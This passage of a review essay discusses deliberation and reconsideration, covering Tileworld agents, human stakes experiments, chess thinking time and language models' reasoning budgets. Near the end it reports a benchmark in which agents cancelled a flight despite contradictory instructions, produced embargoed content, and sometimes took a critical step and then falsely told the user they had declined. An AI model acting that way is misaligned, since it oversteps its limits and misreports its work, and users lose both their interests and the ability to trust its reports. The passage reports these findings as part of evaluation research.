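Pollack and Ringuette's agent reconsidered only if a new hole was worth more than its current target by over a fixed number of points. Cariani notes that they recognised a separate filter may be unnecessary if deliberation is extremely simple. A test in which choosing a hole takes almost no effort could therefore make filtering look less useful than it is.

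In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared agents that reconsidered at every step, at intervals or only after finishing a plan. They used a simpler world without tiles, where the agent scores by reaching a hole. Simari and Parsons report in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* that Kinny and Georgeff found performance depended on how often the agent reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much the agent could see and how reliably its actions worked.

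Schut and Wooldridge used the same simplified world to compare three agents. The cautious agent replanned before every move, the bold one replanned only after finishing its current plan, and the adaptive one decided at each step whether to replan. All three could see the whole grid, and their moves always worked.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Grid | 20 × 20 squares |
| Score for each hole | 10 points |
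| How long a hole lasts | 240 to 960 world steps |
| Time between new holes | 60 to 240 world steps |
| Rate of change (world steps for each agent step) | 1 to 80 |
| Time to make a plan | 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps |
| Trials | 25, each of 15,000 steps |

The adaptive agent carries on towards its current hole if

distance to that hole < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

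The right-hand side is a rough guess at the distance to the nearest new hole, made without using the new holes' actual positions. If the average distance is 10 squares and one hole has probably appeared, the agent carries on if its target is fewer than 10 squares away. If five have probably appeared, it carries on only if the target is fewer than 2 squares away.

Schut and Wooldridge's main measure was effectiveness, the agent's score divided by the highest score it could in principle have achieved. They also counted moves and measured commitment, which runs from 0 for an agent that replans after every move to 1 for one that always completes its plans.

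When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one until the world took about 28 steps for each of the agent's. At higher rates, the cautious agent did better. At a rate of 28, a hole lasts for about 9 to 34 of the agent's moves, and the agent may need up to 19 moves to cross the grid, so a distant target is quite likely to vanish before the agent gets there. At a rate of 1, even the shortest-lived hole lasts for 240 moves.

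The cautious agent did worse in slow worlds, possibly because it kept turning aside for nearer holes and let more distant ones expire. Time spent planning can't explain the result, because planning took no time in this comparison.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than the other two at every rate of change. Its lead over the bold agent shrank as planning took longer, and when each plan took four steps the two were about equally effective, although the adaptive agent made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that the adaptive agent still did better overall, but this depends on counting moves against an agent, which the effectiveness score doesn't do. Slow planning reduced the cautious agent's effectiveness most because it had to make a new plan after every move.

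The adaptive agent's commitment fell as the world changed faster, as expected. It also fell as planning took longer, which is more surprising, because an agent normally has more reason to keep a plan when a new one takes longer to make. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation is that more can change while the agent is planning. But their Tileworld rule also has no term for planning time, although their general theory subtracts the cost of deliberation. For the same number of new holes, the rule would produce just as much replanning if each plan took a hundred times as long to make.

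### How far these agents are from the best possible policy

These experiments compare policies only with one another, so even the best policy tested might be far from optimal. Simari and Parsons tried to measure the gap by calculating what an ideal agent would do from every square with every arrangement of holes. An n × n grid has n² × 2^(n²) such situations, which is about a million for a 4 × 4 grid, more than 10^16 for a 7 × 7 grid, and about 10^123 for the 20 × 20 grid that Schut and Wooldridge used. The calculation becomes impractical beyond a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid.

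Simari and Parsons therefore used approximations. In some, the agent considered only the one, two or three nearest holes, sometimes with a measure of how many other holes were near each one. In another, it saw a 7 × 7 window made from four overlapping 4 × 4 grids, for which it already had ideal policies. They compared these agents with Schut's adaptive agent, which commits to one hole at a time, and ran each agent 20 times at each rate of change.

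The approximations did better than the adaptive agent on the 7 × 7 grid but worse on the 20 × 20 grid. This fits Bratman's argument that intentions help an agent with too many possibilities to evaluate. Nobody could calculate the ideal on the larger grid, so we don't know how close the adaptive agent came to it.

### Dependent decisions in Tileworld

None of these experiments tests the traveller's main problem, because the holes are almost independent of one another. An agent that abandons a hole loses the moves it has made towards it, but doesn't have to redo anything else. Its choice affects later ones only through where it ends up. Simari and Parsons give the example of two equally distant holes, one of which is better because several others are nearby. Even then, the agent plans a route to only one hole at a time.

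Van Zee and Icard's later version of Tileworld adds obstacles and gives the agent several metareasoning strategies, but the agent's task is still to reach particular squares. So we can't use the crossover at a rate of 28 to decide how often the traveller should reopen her choice of date. The simulations also can't show whether an agent should think longer before making its first commitment, because no other plans depend on any of the targets.

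An experiment could make later plans depend on an earlier decision by having the agent choose one of several depots on the grid. The agent then prepares holes one at a time, and each hole earns a reward only if the agent still has the same depot when the hole is due. If it changes depot, it has to prepare the holes again. Depots sometimes close or become less efficient, and new ones open.

The experimenters would vary the number of holes that depend on a depot, perhaps from none to 32, and the number of moves needed to prepare each hole. They should keep the total points available the same, so that differences between settings don't just reflect how many points are on offer. They should also compare 32 holes that take one move each to prepare with four that take eight moves each. Redoing all the preparation takes 32 moves in both cases, so an agent that only counts dependent holes would wrongly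 treat them differently.

Five agents would be enough for a first test:

- a bold agent, which keeps its depot until it closes
- a cautious agent, which reconsiders at every step
- an adaptive agent, which applies a rule like Schut and Wooldridge's to depots and ignores dependents
- an agent that reconsiders only when a rough estimate of the improvement exceeds the cost of redoing its preparations
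- an agent that commits the sunk cost fallacy by also counting moves it can't recover and wouldn't have to repeat

Once it had decided to reconsider, each agent would use the same method to choose a depot and would take into account the work of repeating preparations. Differences in their scores would then come from when they reconsidered. Each agent would also have two versions, one that chose its first depot quickly and one that compared several before preparing any holes. The experimenters would record effectiveness, moves, planning time and the number of preparations the agent had to repeat.

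With no dependents, the bold, cautious and adaptive agents should behave much as they do in ordinary Tileworld. As redoing work takes more effort, the agent that accounts for this effort should outperform the adaptive one, and comparing depots at the start should help more. If the adaptive agent does just as well with 32 dependents, keeping track of them isn't worth the effort in that world. Comparing depots at the start may stop helping when they close very often, because even a well-chosen depot won't last long enough to make up for the time spent choosing it.

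## Whether people think harder when more is at stake

An agent in Tileworld follows whatever rule its designer gives it, but people have to notice for themselves that a decision matters. It is hard to tell from daily life whether they respond to the stakes. If the traveller spends a month choosing a house and a minute choosing lunch, she may be responding to how much the house matters, or only to how hard houses are to compare.

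To separate these explanations, an experimenter can keep the problem the same and change only the reward for a right answer. For example, the experimenter could randomly offer people either €1 or €100 for solving the same puzzle, and tell them the amount before they start. The experimenter then measures effort, such as the time people take or how far they plan ahead, separately from the quality of their answers, because people can think harder and still make the same mistakes.

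A sensible agent won't always put in more effort when the stakes rise. If thinking can't improve the choice, the agent should put in no more effort for a reward five times as large.

### Planning ahead for five times the points

*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2017) ran this test with a game about space travel. On each turn, the player sees one of two pairs of spaceships and picks a ship, which takes her to a planet to collect treasure. Each pair has one ship for each of the two planets. The amount of treasure on each planet drifts over time. Before each turn, a cue shows whether the treasure is worth the normal number of points or several times as many.

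Suppose a player takes a ship to the red planet and finds a lot of treasure there. On her next turn, she sees the other pair of ships. If she only repeats choices that paid off, she has learned nothing about these two. If she plans, she works out which one flies to the red planet and takes it. The researchers used patterns like this to estimate a weight w for each player, where

value of a ship = w × (value from planning) + (1 − w) × (value from past rewards)

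A player with a w of 1 always plans, and one with a w of 0 only repeats what worked.

Among 98 players, the median w was 0.65 when stakes were low and 0.87 when they were high. The average rise was about a third of the standard deviation of the individual changes, so the effect was modest and varied a lot between players.

Another 100 people played an older version of the game, in which ships sometimes go to the wrong planet. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, explains that planning in this version takes effort but does not improve accuracy. In this group, the stakes had almost no effect on w. The players had noticed the cue, because on high-stakes turns they more consistently chose the ship they valued more, and this change was as large as in the other group. They seem to have ignored the higher stakes only when deciding how much to plan,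 which made sense in this version.

The two versions differ in other ways, such as how reliably the ships reach their planets. Players may therefore have followed a simple rule, such as planning when the ships are reliable and the cue signals higher stakes, without weighing effort against accuracy. The earlier paper raises a similar doubt about its own results. Such a rule would be a good trigger for the traveller if it usually picked out the decisions that deserve careful thought.

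Bolenz, Profitt and colleagues (2022), in *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, repeated the test with the version of the game in which planning earns more treasure. Each piece of treasure was worth one point on some turns and five on others. They also measured how much treasure players collected beyond the average amount available. In some games, one pair of ships swapped destinations every 6 to 14 turns, which made planning harder.

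| Players and version | Extra treasure, low stakes | Extra treasure, high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 126 people, ships keep their destinations | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| The same people, ships swap destinations | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 205 other people, ships keep their destinations | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Players planned more in all three cases when the stakes were high, and they also did better. Some of the improvement may have come from choosing less erratically, as Kool and colleagues' players did, rather than from planning. The gains were small compared with the nine pieces of treasure a planet could hold.

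Players planned more when the stakes were higher, but less when the ships swapped destinations, which made the turn harder. The drop occurred whether the turn was worth one point or five. Someone who saw only how much players planned could have mistaken a hard turn for an unimportant one.

Some players hardly changed their planning with the stakes. How strongly a player responded to the stakes was almost unrelated to their score on a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort. Bolenz and colleagues had expected the players who responded least to be people who enjoy thinking and so plan even when little depends on it.

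### A month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) offered 1,236 students in Nairobi a bonus for solving problems that people often get wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each session a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 (about $130). The larger sum was 108% of the median participant's monthly income.

The problems were of four kinds:

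- Reflection questions have a tempting wrong answer. One was the bat-and-ball problem. Another asked how long 10 nurses need to measure the blood pressure of 10 patients if 5 nurses need 5 minutes for 5 patients. The answer is 5 minutes.
- Base-rate questions ask what a piece of evidence shows about a rare condition. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. A woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but most people guess far higher. An easier version used numbers of women and a diagram instead of percentages.
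- Card problems test a rule. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and someone claims that every card with an even number is green on the other side. To check, one has to turn over the 8 and the brown card. An easier version put the same logic in a bar, where the participant had to catch anyone drinking alcohol under age.
- Estimation questions asked for a quantity, such as how many minutes sunlight takes to reach Jupiter. Participants first compared the answer with an irrelevant number, which tends to pull estimates towards it.

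The table shows the results for problems with a single correct answer. The last column is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the improvement.

| Problem | Seconds per question, standard then high stakes | Correct at standard stakes | Change at high stakes | Largest plausible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 157, then 213 | 38% | +10 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, percentages | 303, then 445 | 11% | −3 points | 4 points |
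| Base rates, numbers and diagram | 369, then 560 | 25% | +8 points | 18 points |
| Cards | 175, then 227 | 19% | −5 points | 3 points |
| The same logic in a bar | 106, then 135 | 59% | +3 points | 14 points |

Participants took longer on every kind of problem when the stakes were higher, by 39% on average, but their answers improved by a statistically significant amount only on the reflection questions. On the estimation questions they took 24% longer, but the irrelevant number influenced them just as much. When that number was about 60 higher, their estimates were about 30 higher at either level of stakes.

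Before seeing the results, 68 economists and Harvard students predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by about 25% on average. They overestimated the effect on every problem.

Enke and colleagues suggest that performance on the reflection questions improved because solving them takes little more than doubting one's gut feeling. Anyone who checks whether the ball could cost ten cents will find that it couldn't. The base-rate and card problems have to be approached in the right way, which people don't readily find by trying harder. The same reasoning may explain why higher stakes improved results in the spaceship game, whose players already knew how to plan and saw after each turn how well their choice had paid off.

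Within each level of stakes, participants who spent an extra minute on a problem were only about one percentage point more likely to solve it. This correlation is a poor measure of how much an extra minute helps. Some people take longer because they are stuck, which can hide the benefit of checking an answer. On the reflection questions, the higher bonus increased the time spent by less than a minute but raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

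It is harder to say whether participants should have thought for even longer. When a question has one definite answer, the best amount of thinking can grow very slowly with the stakes, as it did when the traveller knew that one hotel was better by a fixed amount. A 39% increase may therefore be reasonable for a hundredfold increase in stakes. But the experimenters paid for one of two questions, chosen at random, so an extra percentage point on one of them was worth 65 shillings on average, about a sixth of the median participant's daily income. If another minute really gained that much, most people should have taken it, yet no one used all the time available.

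Enke and colleagues couldn't tell whether participants stopped thinking because it was unpleasant, because they expected it not to help, or because they were already sure of their answers. The last explanation is plausible. Average confidence was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7 for both the reflection and the card problems, although most answers were wrong except on the bar version. Confidence rose little, if at all, with the stakes. An agent that stops thinking when it feels sure would have stopped too early on many of these problems.

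### Thinking time in online chess

Chess players have to judge for themselves which moves matter, and time they spend on one move is unavailable for the rest. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) used 12.5 million games from the website Lichess to study how players divide their time.

To estimate what thinking was worth in each position, they ran a strong chess program twice. The program chose a move after looking one move ahead, and again after looking 15 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. The benefit of computation is then

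benefit = chance of winning with the deep search's move − chance of winning with the shallow search's move

Both chances come from the deeper search and ignore the time left on the clock.

Players spent longer on positions where the benefit was greater at all 11 of the site's standard time limits. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move in ten-minute games and 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games, about 1% of the total time in each. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, but the difference was modest.

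Russek and colleagues also calculated the expected benefit of thinking, which accounts for a player's uncertainty about each move beforehand. Suppose a player's first idea is the best move, but two others look nearly as good and might turn out better. Checking them is reasonable, even though it won't change the choice. Players spent longer on such positions, and the expected benefit predicted their thinking time better than the actual benefit did.

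Players responded less accurately to the cost of time. The researchers measured how quickly a player's chance of winning falls as the clock runs down, and found that someone weighing this cost should speed up as time gets short. Real players were slowest in the middle of the game. One likely reason they started faster is that people memorise opening moves and the program doesn't.

These results don't isolate the effect of stakes. Thinking longer has a large benefit when a mistake would be serious and the quick choice is likely to be a mistake. Players may have slowed down because the position was confusing, without judging how much depended on it. An experiment could separate the effect of stakes from that of confusion by offering different prizes for solving the same chess position.

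### Thinking too long about nearly equal options

If people respond mainly to confusion, we would expect them to waste time on choices where the options are about equally good. Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014) found in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling* that they consistently do. The paper uses a drift-diffusion model of choice, in which noisy evidence accumulates until one option is far enough ahead.

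A simple version shows how much time this can waste. Let d be the difference in value between two options, and let the evidence favour the better one by kd per second on average, with random noise of variance 1 per second. The person chooses as soon as one option leads by a. Then

average time = (a / kd) × tanh(akd)

average gain over tossing a coin = (d / 2) × tanh(akd)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Dividing the gain by the time gives

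gain per second = kd² / 2a

Halving the difference between the options therefore cuts the gain per second to a quarter. Here are the figures for k = 1 and a = 2.

| Difference between the options | Average seconds | Average gain | Gain per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The person spends twice as long choosing between options that differ by 0.1 as between options that differ by 1, and gains about a fiftieth as much. The traveller who spends an evening choosing between two similar hotels is an example of this.

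In this model, a harder comparison makes evidence accumulate more slowly, so the person takes longer even if little depends on the choice. Higher stakes instead give the person a reason to demand a bigger lead for one option before choosing it. Someone who always demands the same lead will think longest about the hardest comparisons, however much is at stake.

The same habit could explain much of the chess result. A player who thinks until one move looks clearly better will slow down in confusing positions, and those positions often contain a move worth finding. The habit works less well for choosing between hotels, where people are usually unsure because either hotel would be fine.

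Krajbich and colleagues report that a simple intervention made participants better off. A time limit is a natural remedy because slow progress is a sign that the options are close in value. But poor evidence can also slow a decision, so the limit should depend on the stakes. The traveller might stop comparing hotels after five minutes but keep thinking about the date.

### Whether pressure or extra thought makes choices worse

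Higher stakes can slow people down without helping them. Algermissen and den Ouden, in *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, had 55 people decide whether to press a button for each of several pictures of gems. People tend to act when they hope for a reward and hold back when they fear a loss, even when the opposite is correct. On half the turns, a red circle showed that five times as many points were at stake. Participants then responded more slowly but were no better at overcoming the bias. The slower responses may have reflected hesitation more than thought, which is a weakness of using response time to measure effort.

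These participants lost time, but that isn't evidence that pressure made their choices worse. The students in Enke and colleagues' study did slightly worse on the card problem and the base-rate problem with percentages when the stakes were high, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Real harm is still possible, because the confidence intervals allow a fall of about 13 percentage points on the card problem and 9 on the base-rate problem.

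Psychologists call it choking when people perform worse because a lot depends on the result. Enke and colleagues point out that a 2009 study of choking by Dan Ariely and others used tasks such as throwing darts, fitting pieces into frames and memorising sequences. Worrying about a large prize could easily spoil a throw or make someone forget a sequence. It needn't have the same effect on someone who can write down the options and return to them the next day.

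There is little sign that extra thought, without added pressure, does harm in problems with a correct answer. Enke and colleagues found that slower participants were slightly more accurate, and Russek and colleagues cite several studies in which both novices and experts tended to play better chess when they had more time. Matters of taste are harder to test because they have no correct answer. Showing that reflection made someone choose a worse hotel would require an independent measure, such as how satisfied guests were after staying there. Experiments should also vary thinking time and reward separately, since a large reward increases both thought and pressure.

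### What this means for designing an agent

Recognising that the stakes are high doesn't always lead to more effort, and more effort doesn't always lead to better decisions. The players of the older spaceship game recognised the stakes but didn't plan more, which was sensible because more planning wouldn't have helped. The students who worked on the cards for a month's income spent 30% more time but did no better. About two-thirds of the students in that experiment could later recall the exact bonus, so a clearer announcement would probably not have helped them much.

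A designer should therefore test recognition, deliberation and choice separately. To test recognition, she can change only the stakes and see whether the agent flags the decision. She can then check whether the agent deliberates more after a flag, and whether it chooses better than it would have without the extra deliberation. If the agent flags the right decisions but chooses no better, lowering its threshold for flagging will only make it waste more time.

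Such an agent may need a different method. In Enke and colleagues' experiment, changing how a problem was presented often improved answers more than multiplying the reward by a hundred. At standard stakes, participants solved the card problem 19% of the time and a version with the same logic set in a bar 59% of the time. Replacing percentages with numbers of women and a diagram raised correct answers to the base-rate questions from 11% to 25%. If the traveller is still confused after comparing five weeks for half an hour, she may gain more from putting the exams, the grant deadline and her colleagues' absences on one calendar than from another half-hour with the same list.

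## Whether language models think harder when more is at stake

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A reasoning model writes out its working before answering, sometimes for thousands of tokens. The length of the working is a rough measure of how much the model has deliberated.

Suppose the traveller asks such a model to check two sums: her share of a restaurant bill and the dose of her daughter's medicine. The sums are equally difficult, but the dose deserves a second check because a mistake in it could do serious harm. A model that matches its effort only to difficulty will put the same effort into both.

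### What determines how long a model reasons

Users can often set how much a model reasons, from low to extra high. To measure how much this setting matters, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, ran 11 models at several levels on problems that combine different kinds of reasoning. They placed the results on a single ability scale, with about 3 units between the strongest and weakest entries. Moving from low to high raised six of the models by 0.6 to 0.9 units, which is comparable to the gap between two leading models. Extra reasoning added almost nothing near the highest setting, where GPT-5.4 Pro gained 0.01 units from high to extra high.

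This setting matches the stakes only if the user adjusts it. If the traveller selects the high level for the medicine question and the low level for the bill question, she has recognised the important one herself.

A router is a quick program that reads each question and sends it either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons longer. In principle, it could look for signs that a mistake would be serious, such as a mention of medicine. But it is easier to train a router to predict difficulty, because a developer can check which questions the fast model gets wrong.

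At any one setting, models tend to write more about harder problems. Patel and colleagues found this in essentially every model they tested. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) reports the same for DeepSeek and Qwen models on puzzles where the model had to work out which two of 3 to 16 variables determined an outcome. The models mostly tested one pair after another when there were few variables, but with more variables they tended to go through the evidence item by item and eliminate the pairs that didn't fit, except in puzzles where this would eliminate few pairs at a time. Hu and colleagues conclude that models learn to economise even when their training doesn't penalise long reasoning. The change of method is better evidence for this than the length of the working, since a model that always goes through every item will also write more when there are more items.

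### An exam with one shared budget

One way to vary the stakes for a model is to give it an exam in which some questions are worth more than others. Say a model has 9,000 tokens for three questions. The first is worth 2 points and needs 6,000 tokens, the second is worth 15 and needs 5,000, and the third is worth 10 and needs 4,000. If the model takes them in order, it finishes only the first and scores 2. If it skips the first, it finishes the other two and scores 25.

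Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, set exams of this kind with 5, 10 or 20 competition maths questions. At the start, the model saw all the questions, their points and its total token limit. It could work in any order, skip questions or return to them. The researchers made 50 exams of each length and kept the questions the same while changing the points, the order and the instructions.

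They tested seven models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen in two sizes (7 and 14 billion parameters), Qwen3 in three sizes (8, 14 and 32 billion), and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. There were four ways of assigning points:

- Every question was worth 10 points.
- Each question was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15.
- Harder questions were worth more.
- Easier questions were worth more.

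To measure effort, Fan and colleagues split each model's working at the question labels and counted the tokens in between. They then calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 between effort and points would mean that questions with more points always got more tokens, and 0 would mean no such tendency. The table gives averages for the seven models.

| Correlation | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
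|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Effort and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Order of working and position in the exam | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |

The models largely worked through the exam questions in order and reasoned less about later ones, regardless of how much they were worth. A model has more to gain from choosing its questions well on a longer exam, but as exams got longer, the advantage given to questions near the top grew most.

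The correlation between effort and points was small on average, but it varied by model. In exams of 20 questions, it was between 0.17 and 0.23 for the three Qwen3 models. It was close to zero for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, so the two models that were best at solving questions were no better than the others at choosing among them.

DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on only 23% of the questions in the longest exams. A tight budget forces a model to skip some questions, but it chose poorly which ones to skip. Fan and colleagues estimated how many tokens each model needed for each question by giving it the question separately, with a limit of 40,960 tokens. They used these estimates to identify the questions that offered each model the most points per token. In exams of 10 questions with random points and the easiest questions first, the questions that models worked on overlapped with these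 best-value questions by 59%, the same as chance would produce, and with the earliest questions by 76%.

The model spent about a third of its tokens on questions it had failed even with the large budget. It couldn't have predicted these failures, but it could have stopped working on the questions sooner.

A simple alternative is to divide the tokens equally and solve each question separately. In exams of 5 questions, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. In exams of 20, all seven models scored lower than with the equal split, by 5 points on average. Some of that loss may occur because seeing 20 questions at once is distracting.

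### What happened when the instructions or the points changed

Fan and colleagues reminded models that questions differ in difficulty and in how much reasoning they need, and asked them to plan their token use wisely. With this reminder, the five smaller models did substantial work on 54% of the questions in 20-question exams, up from 40%. But they still worked mostly in the order the questions appeared, and the average correlation between their effort and a question's points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. For Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.20 to 0.03. The models had spread their tokens more evenly, which helps only if the additional questions are worth the effort. The reminder mentioned difficulty but not points, which may have led the models to focus on the wrong one.

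The researchers also changed how many points each question was worth, without changing the questions. When easier questions are worth more and come first, a model can do well by working down the page. If the order is reversed, working down the page means starting with the questions that take the most work and are worth the least. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro still mostly worked down the page, and their scores fell by 16 and 19 percentage points on average.

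Fan and colleagues conclude that repricing produced little strategic change, but their results for the smaller models seem more mixed. The next table shows how closely those models followed the printed order in exams with the hardest questions first. A lower figure means they moved later questions forward.

| Model | Harder questions worth more | All worth the same | Easier questions worth more |
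|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.25 |

The questions and their order are the same in all three columns, so only the points can explain a consistent difference. When the later questions were worth more, four of the five models were much more likely to start with them, and Qwen3-32B tended to answer from the bottom of the page up. The points must therefore have influenced these models to some extent. Values that rose steadily down the page may have been easier to use than random ones.

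These exams are an imperfect test of whether models respond to stakes. Nobody is harmed if a model loses 15 points, and a model that ignored points might still be careful about a dose of medicine. The study also didn't include the largest proprietary models. The prompt ended by telling the model to think through each question carefully, which is a reason to answer the questions in order and not skip any.

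Training may partly explain this. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned to reason by earning rewards for correct final answers. If every correct answer earns the same reward and every question has its own budget, a model never has to learn which questions to give less thought.

### Training models to ration their reasoning

Developers can put the price of reasoning into the reward itself. An early attempt was De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, who based their reward on the value of computation:

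reward = log P(right answer after reasoning) − log P(right answer without it) − γ × number of tokens

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, and γ is the penalty for each token. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each training question. The researchers kept those that scored above the average for that question, trained the model to write more like them, and repeated the process.

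Compared with a method that rewards only correct answers, the new method shortened the written reasoning by 23% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and by 32% in one with 8 billion, without lowering accuracy. Both models shortened it more on questions they could already answer without reasoning, so they hadn't just learned to write less about everything.

The reward has no term for stakes, but adding one would be simple. If a right answer to a question is worth s times as much as usual, the trainer can multiply the gain from reasoning by s, which has the same effect as dividing the penalty for each token by s. The training questions would also need to vary in stakes and give some sign of those stakes in the text. Otherwise the model could not learn which questions warrant extra tokens.

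The logarithms would also have to be removed. Under this formula, reasoning that raises the chance of a right answer from 1% to 4% scores the same as reasoning that raises it from 20% to 80%, because both multiply the chance by four. If a right answer is worth 100 units to the user, the first improvement adds 3 units of expected value and the second adds 60.

Two projects from 2026 come closer to the exam problem. As Fan and colleagues describe them, *ROI-Reasoning*, by Zhao, Qi and Sun, trains models to solve or skip questions under a shared token limit, but keeps the questions in a fixed order. *TRIAGE*, by Nazi and Dipta, requires a model to commit to a plan for dividing its budget before it starts, and evaluates the plan. A model could do well on *TRIAGE* and still abandon its plan while working on a hard question. The exams can't show whether a model that used its budget badly had planned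 badly or failed to follow a good plan, so the two tests complement each other.

On long tasks, an agent also has to manage what it keeps in its context. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, gave web-searching agents one tool for saving their plan and verified facts, and another for clearing everything else. The agent decides when to use each. With instructions alone, these tools raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on a set of research questions from 60% to 65%. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gained only one percentage point from instructions but rose from 19% to 43% after training. The saved plan would be a good place to flag a high-stakes decision, since it remains when the agent clears the rest. But these agents learned to save whatever helped them reach a correct answer, and their training didn't mark some decisions as more serious than others.

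### When thinking lets the situation get worse

In Zheng, Mao and colleagues' *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025), agents rescue objects from simulated fires, floods and winds. Many such simulations pause while the model thinks, but this one keeps running, so the agents lose time by thinking, like the Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching.

GPT-5 saved 73% of the value at risk in the fire scenarios when the clock was stopped while it decided, but only 35% when the clock kept running. The share saved by Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which took almost ten seconds over each decision, fell from 71% to 18%. A simple set of rules that produced decisions instantly saved about a third in both conditions.

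The best agent in the study combined quick and careful procedures. A language model prepared a list of targets, and the agent worked through it without stopping to think at each step, while another model checked in the background whether the current action still made sense. Across the three kinds of disaster, this agent saved 44% of the value, compared with 25% for the best agent that waited for a language model at every decision.

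It also has a trigger that responds to stakes. The agent makes a new list when its surroundings have changed enough since the last one, and a change to a valuable object counts for more. The weight of an object with value v is

w = 1 + βv

where β is a number that the designer chooses. Objects start with a value of 5 or 1. If β were 1, a change to a valuable object would count three times as much as a change to a cheap one. The researchers wrote this rule themselves and supplied the values, so it doesn't show that a language model would notice what matters. It does show how little computation a stakes-sensitive trigger needs once someone has assigned the values.

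### Whether agents stop before steps they cannot undo

An agent that books flights or moves money can do harm by acting when it should have stopped. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task has a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. The agent then has to refuse or ask for clarification without taking the critical step.

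An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses, and one that chooses between the two at random averages at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models handled 81% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59% of those where they should have stopped. Models that were good at one were not necessarily good at the other. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer versions became better at completing tasks and worse at stopping.

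In the High Stakes group of tasks, the agent has a reason to stop that it could recognise before using any tool. Agents scored about 36% on average on these tasks, against 67% on tasks where they lacked a tool they needed. A missing tool is hard to overlook because the agent can't proceed without it, but an agent can use a working tool without considering how much damage it could do.

Liu and colleagues also compared tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, with tasks that only ask for a report. On tasks where they should have stopped, agents declined 63% of the first kind and 62% of the second. Agents that make this many mistakes should make fewer where a mistake does damage, and these agents didn't. An ideal agent would also show no difference, but only because it would stop every time. The comparison is rough, since the two kinds of task differ in other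 ways and some changes are easy to reverse.

Some agents noticed the problem too late. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have stopped, agents took the critical step or delivered the report, then told the user they had declined. These false reports are worse than open mistakes because the user has no reason to check.

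In some tasks, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started using its tools. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent carried on even though a tool had already returned the relevant information. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content.

A designer doesn't have to rely on the model to notice when the stakes are high. The simulated workplaces had 541 tools, of which 176 could change something. A program outside the model could require a check before any of those 176 tools runs. Liu and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in which a checkpoint blocks an action if the instructions are incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. The designer could exempt changes that are quick to undo, such as saving a draft.

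Telling an agent to question itself can make it behave worse, as Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) found in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*. They gave a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a version of a well-known test of children's patience. At each simulated minute, the agent could eat a marshmallow for one point or keep waiting, and it got two points if it waited to the end. Some agents had to ask themselves questions before every decision, while others could choose whether to.

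Of the agents that could choose whether to question themselves, 77.6% waited to the end, compared with 74.1% of those that had to question themselves. Compulsory questioning multiplied the odds of eating in any given minute by 1.42. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions kept the agent's attention on the temptation.

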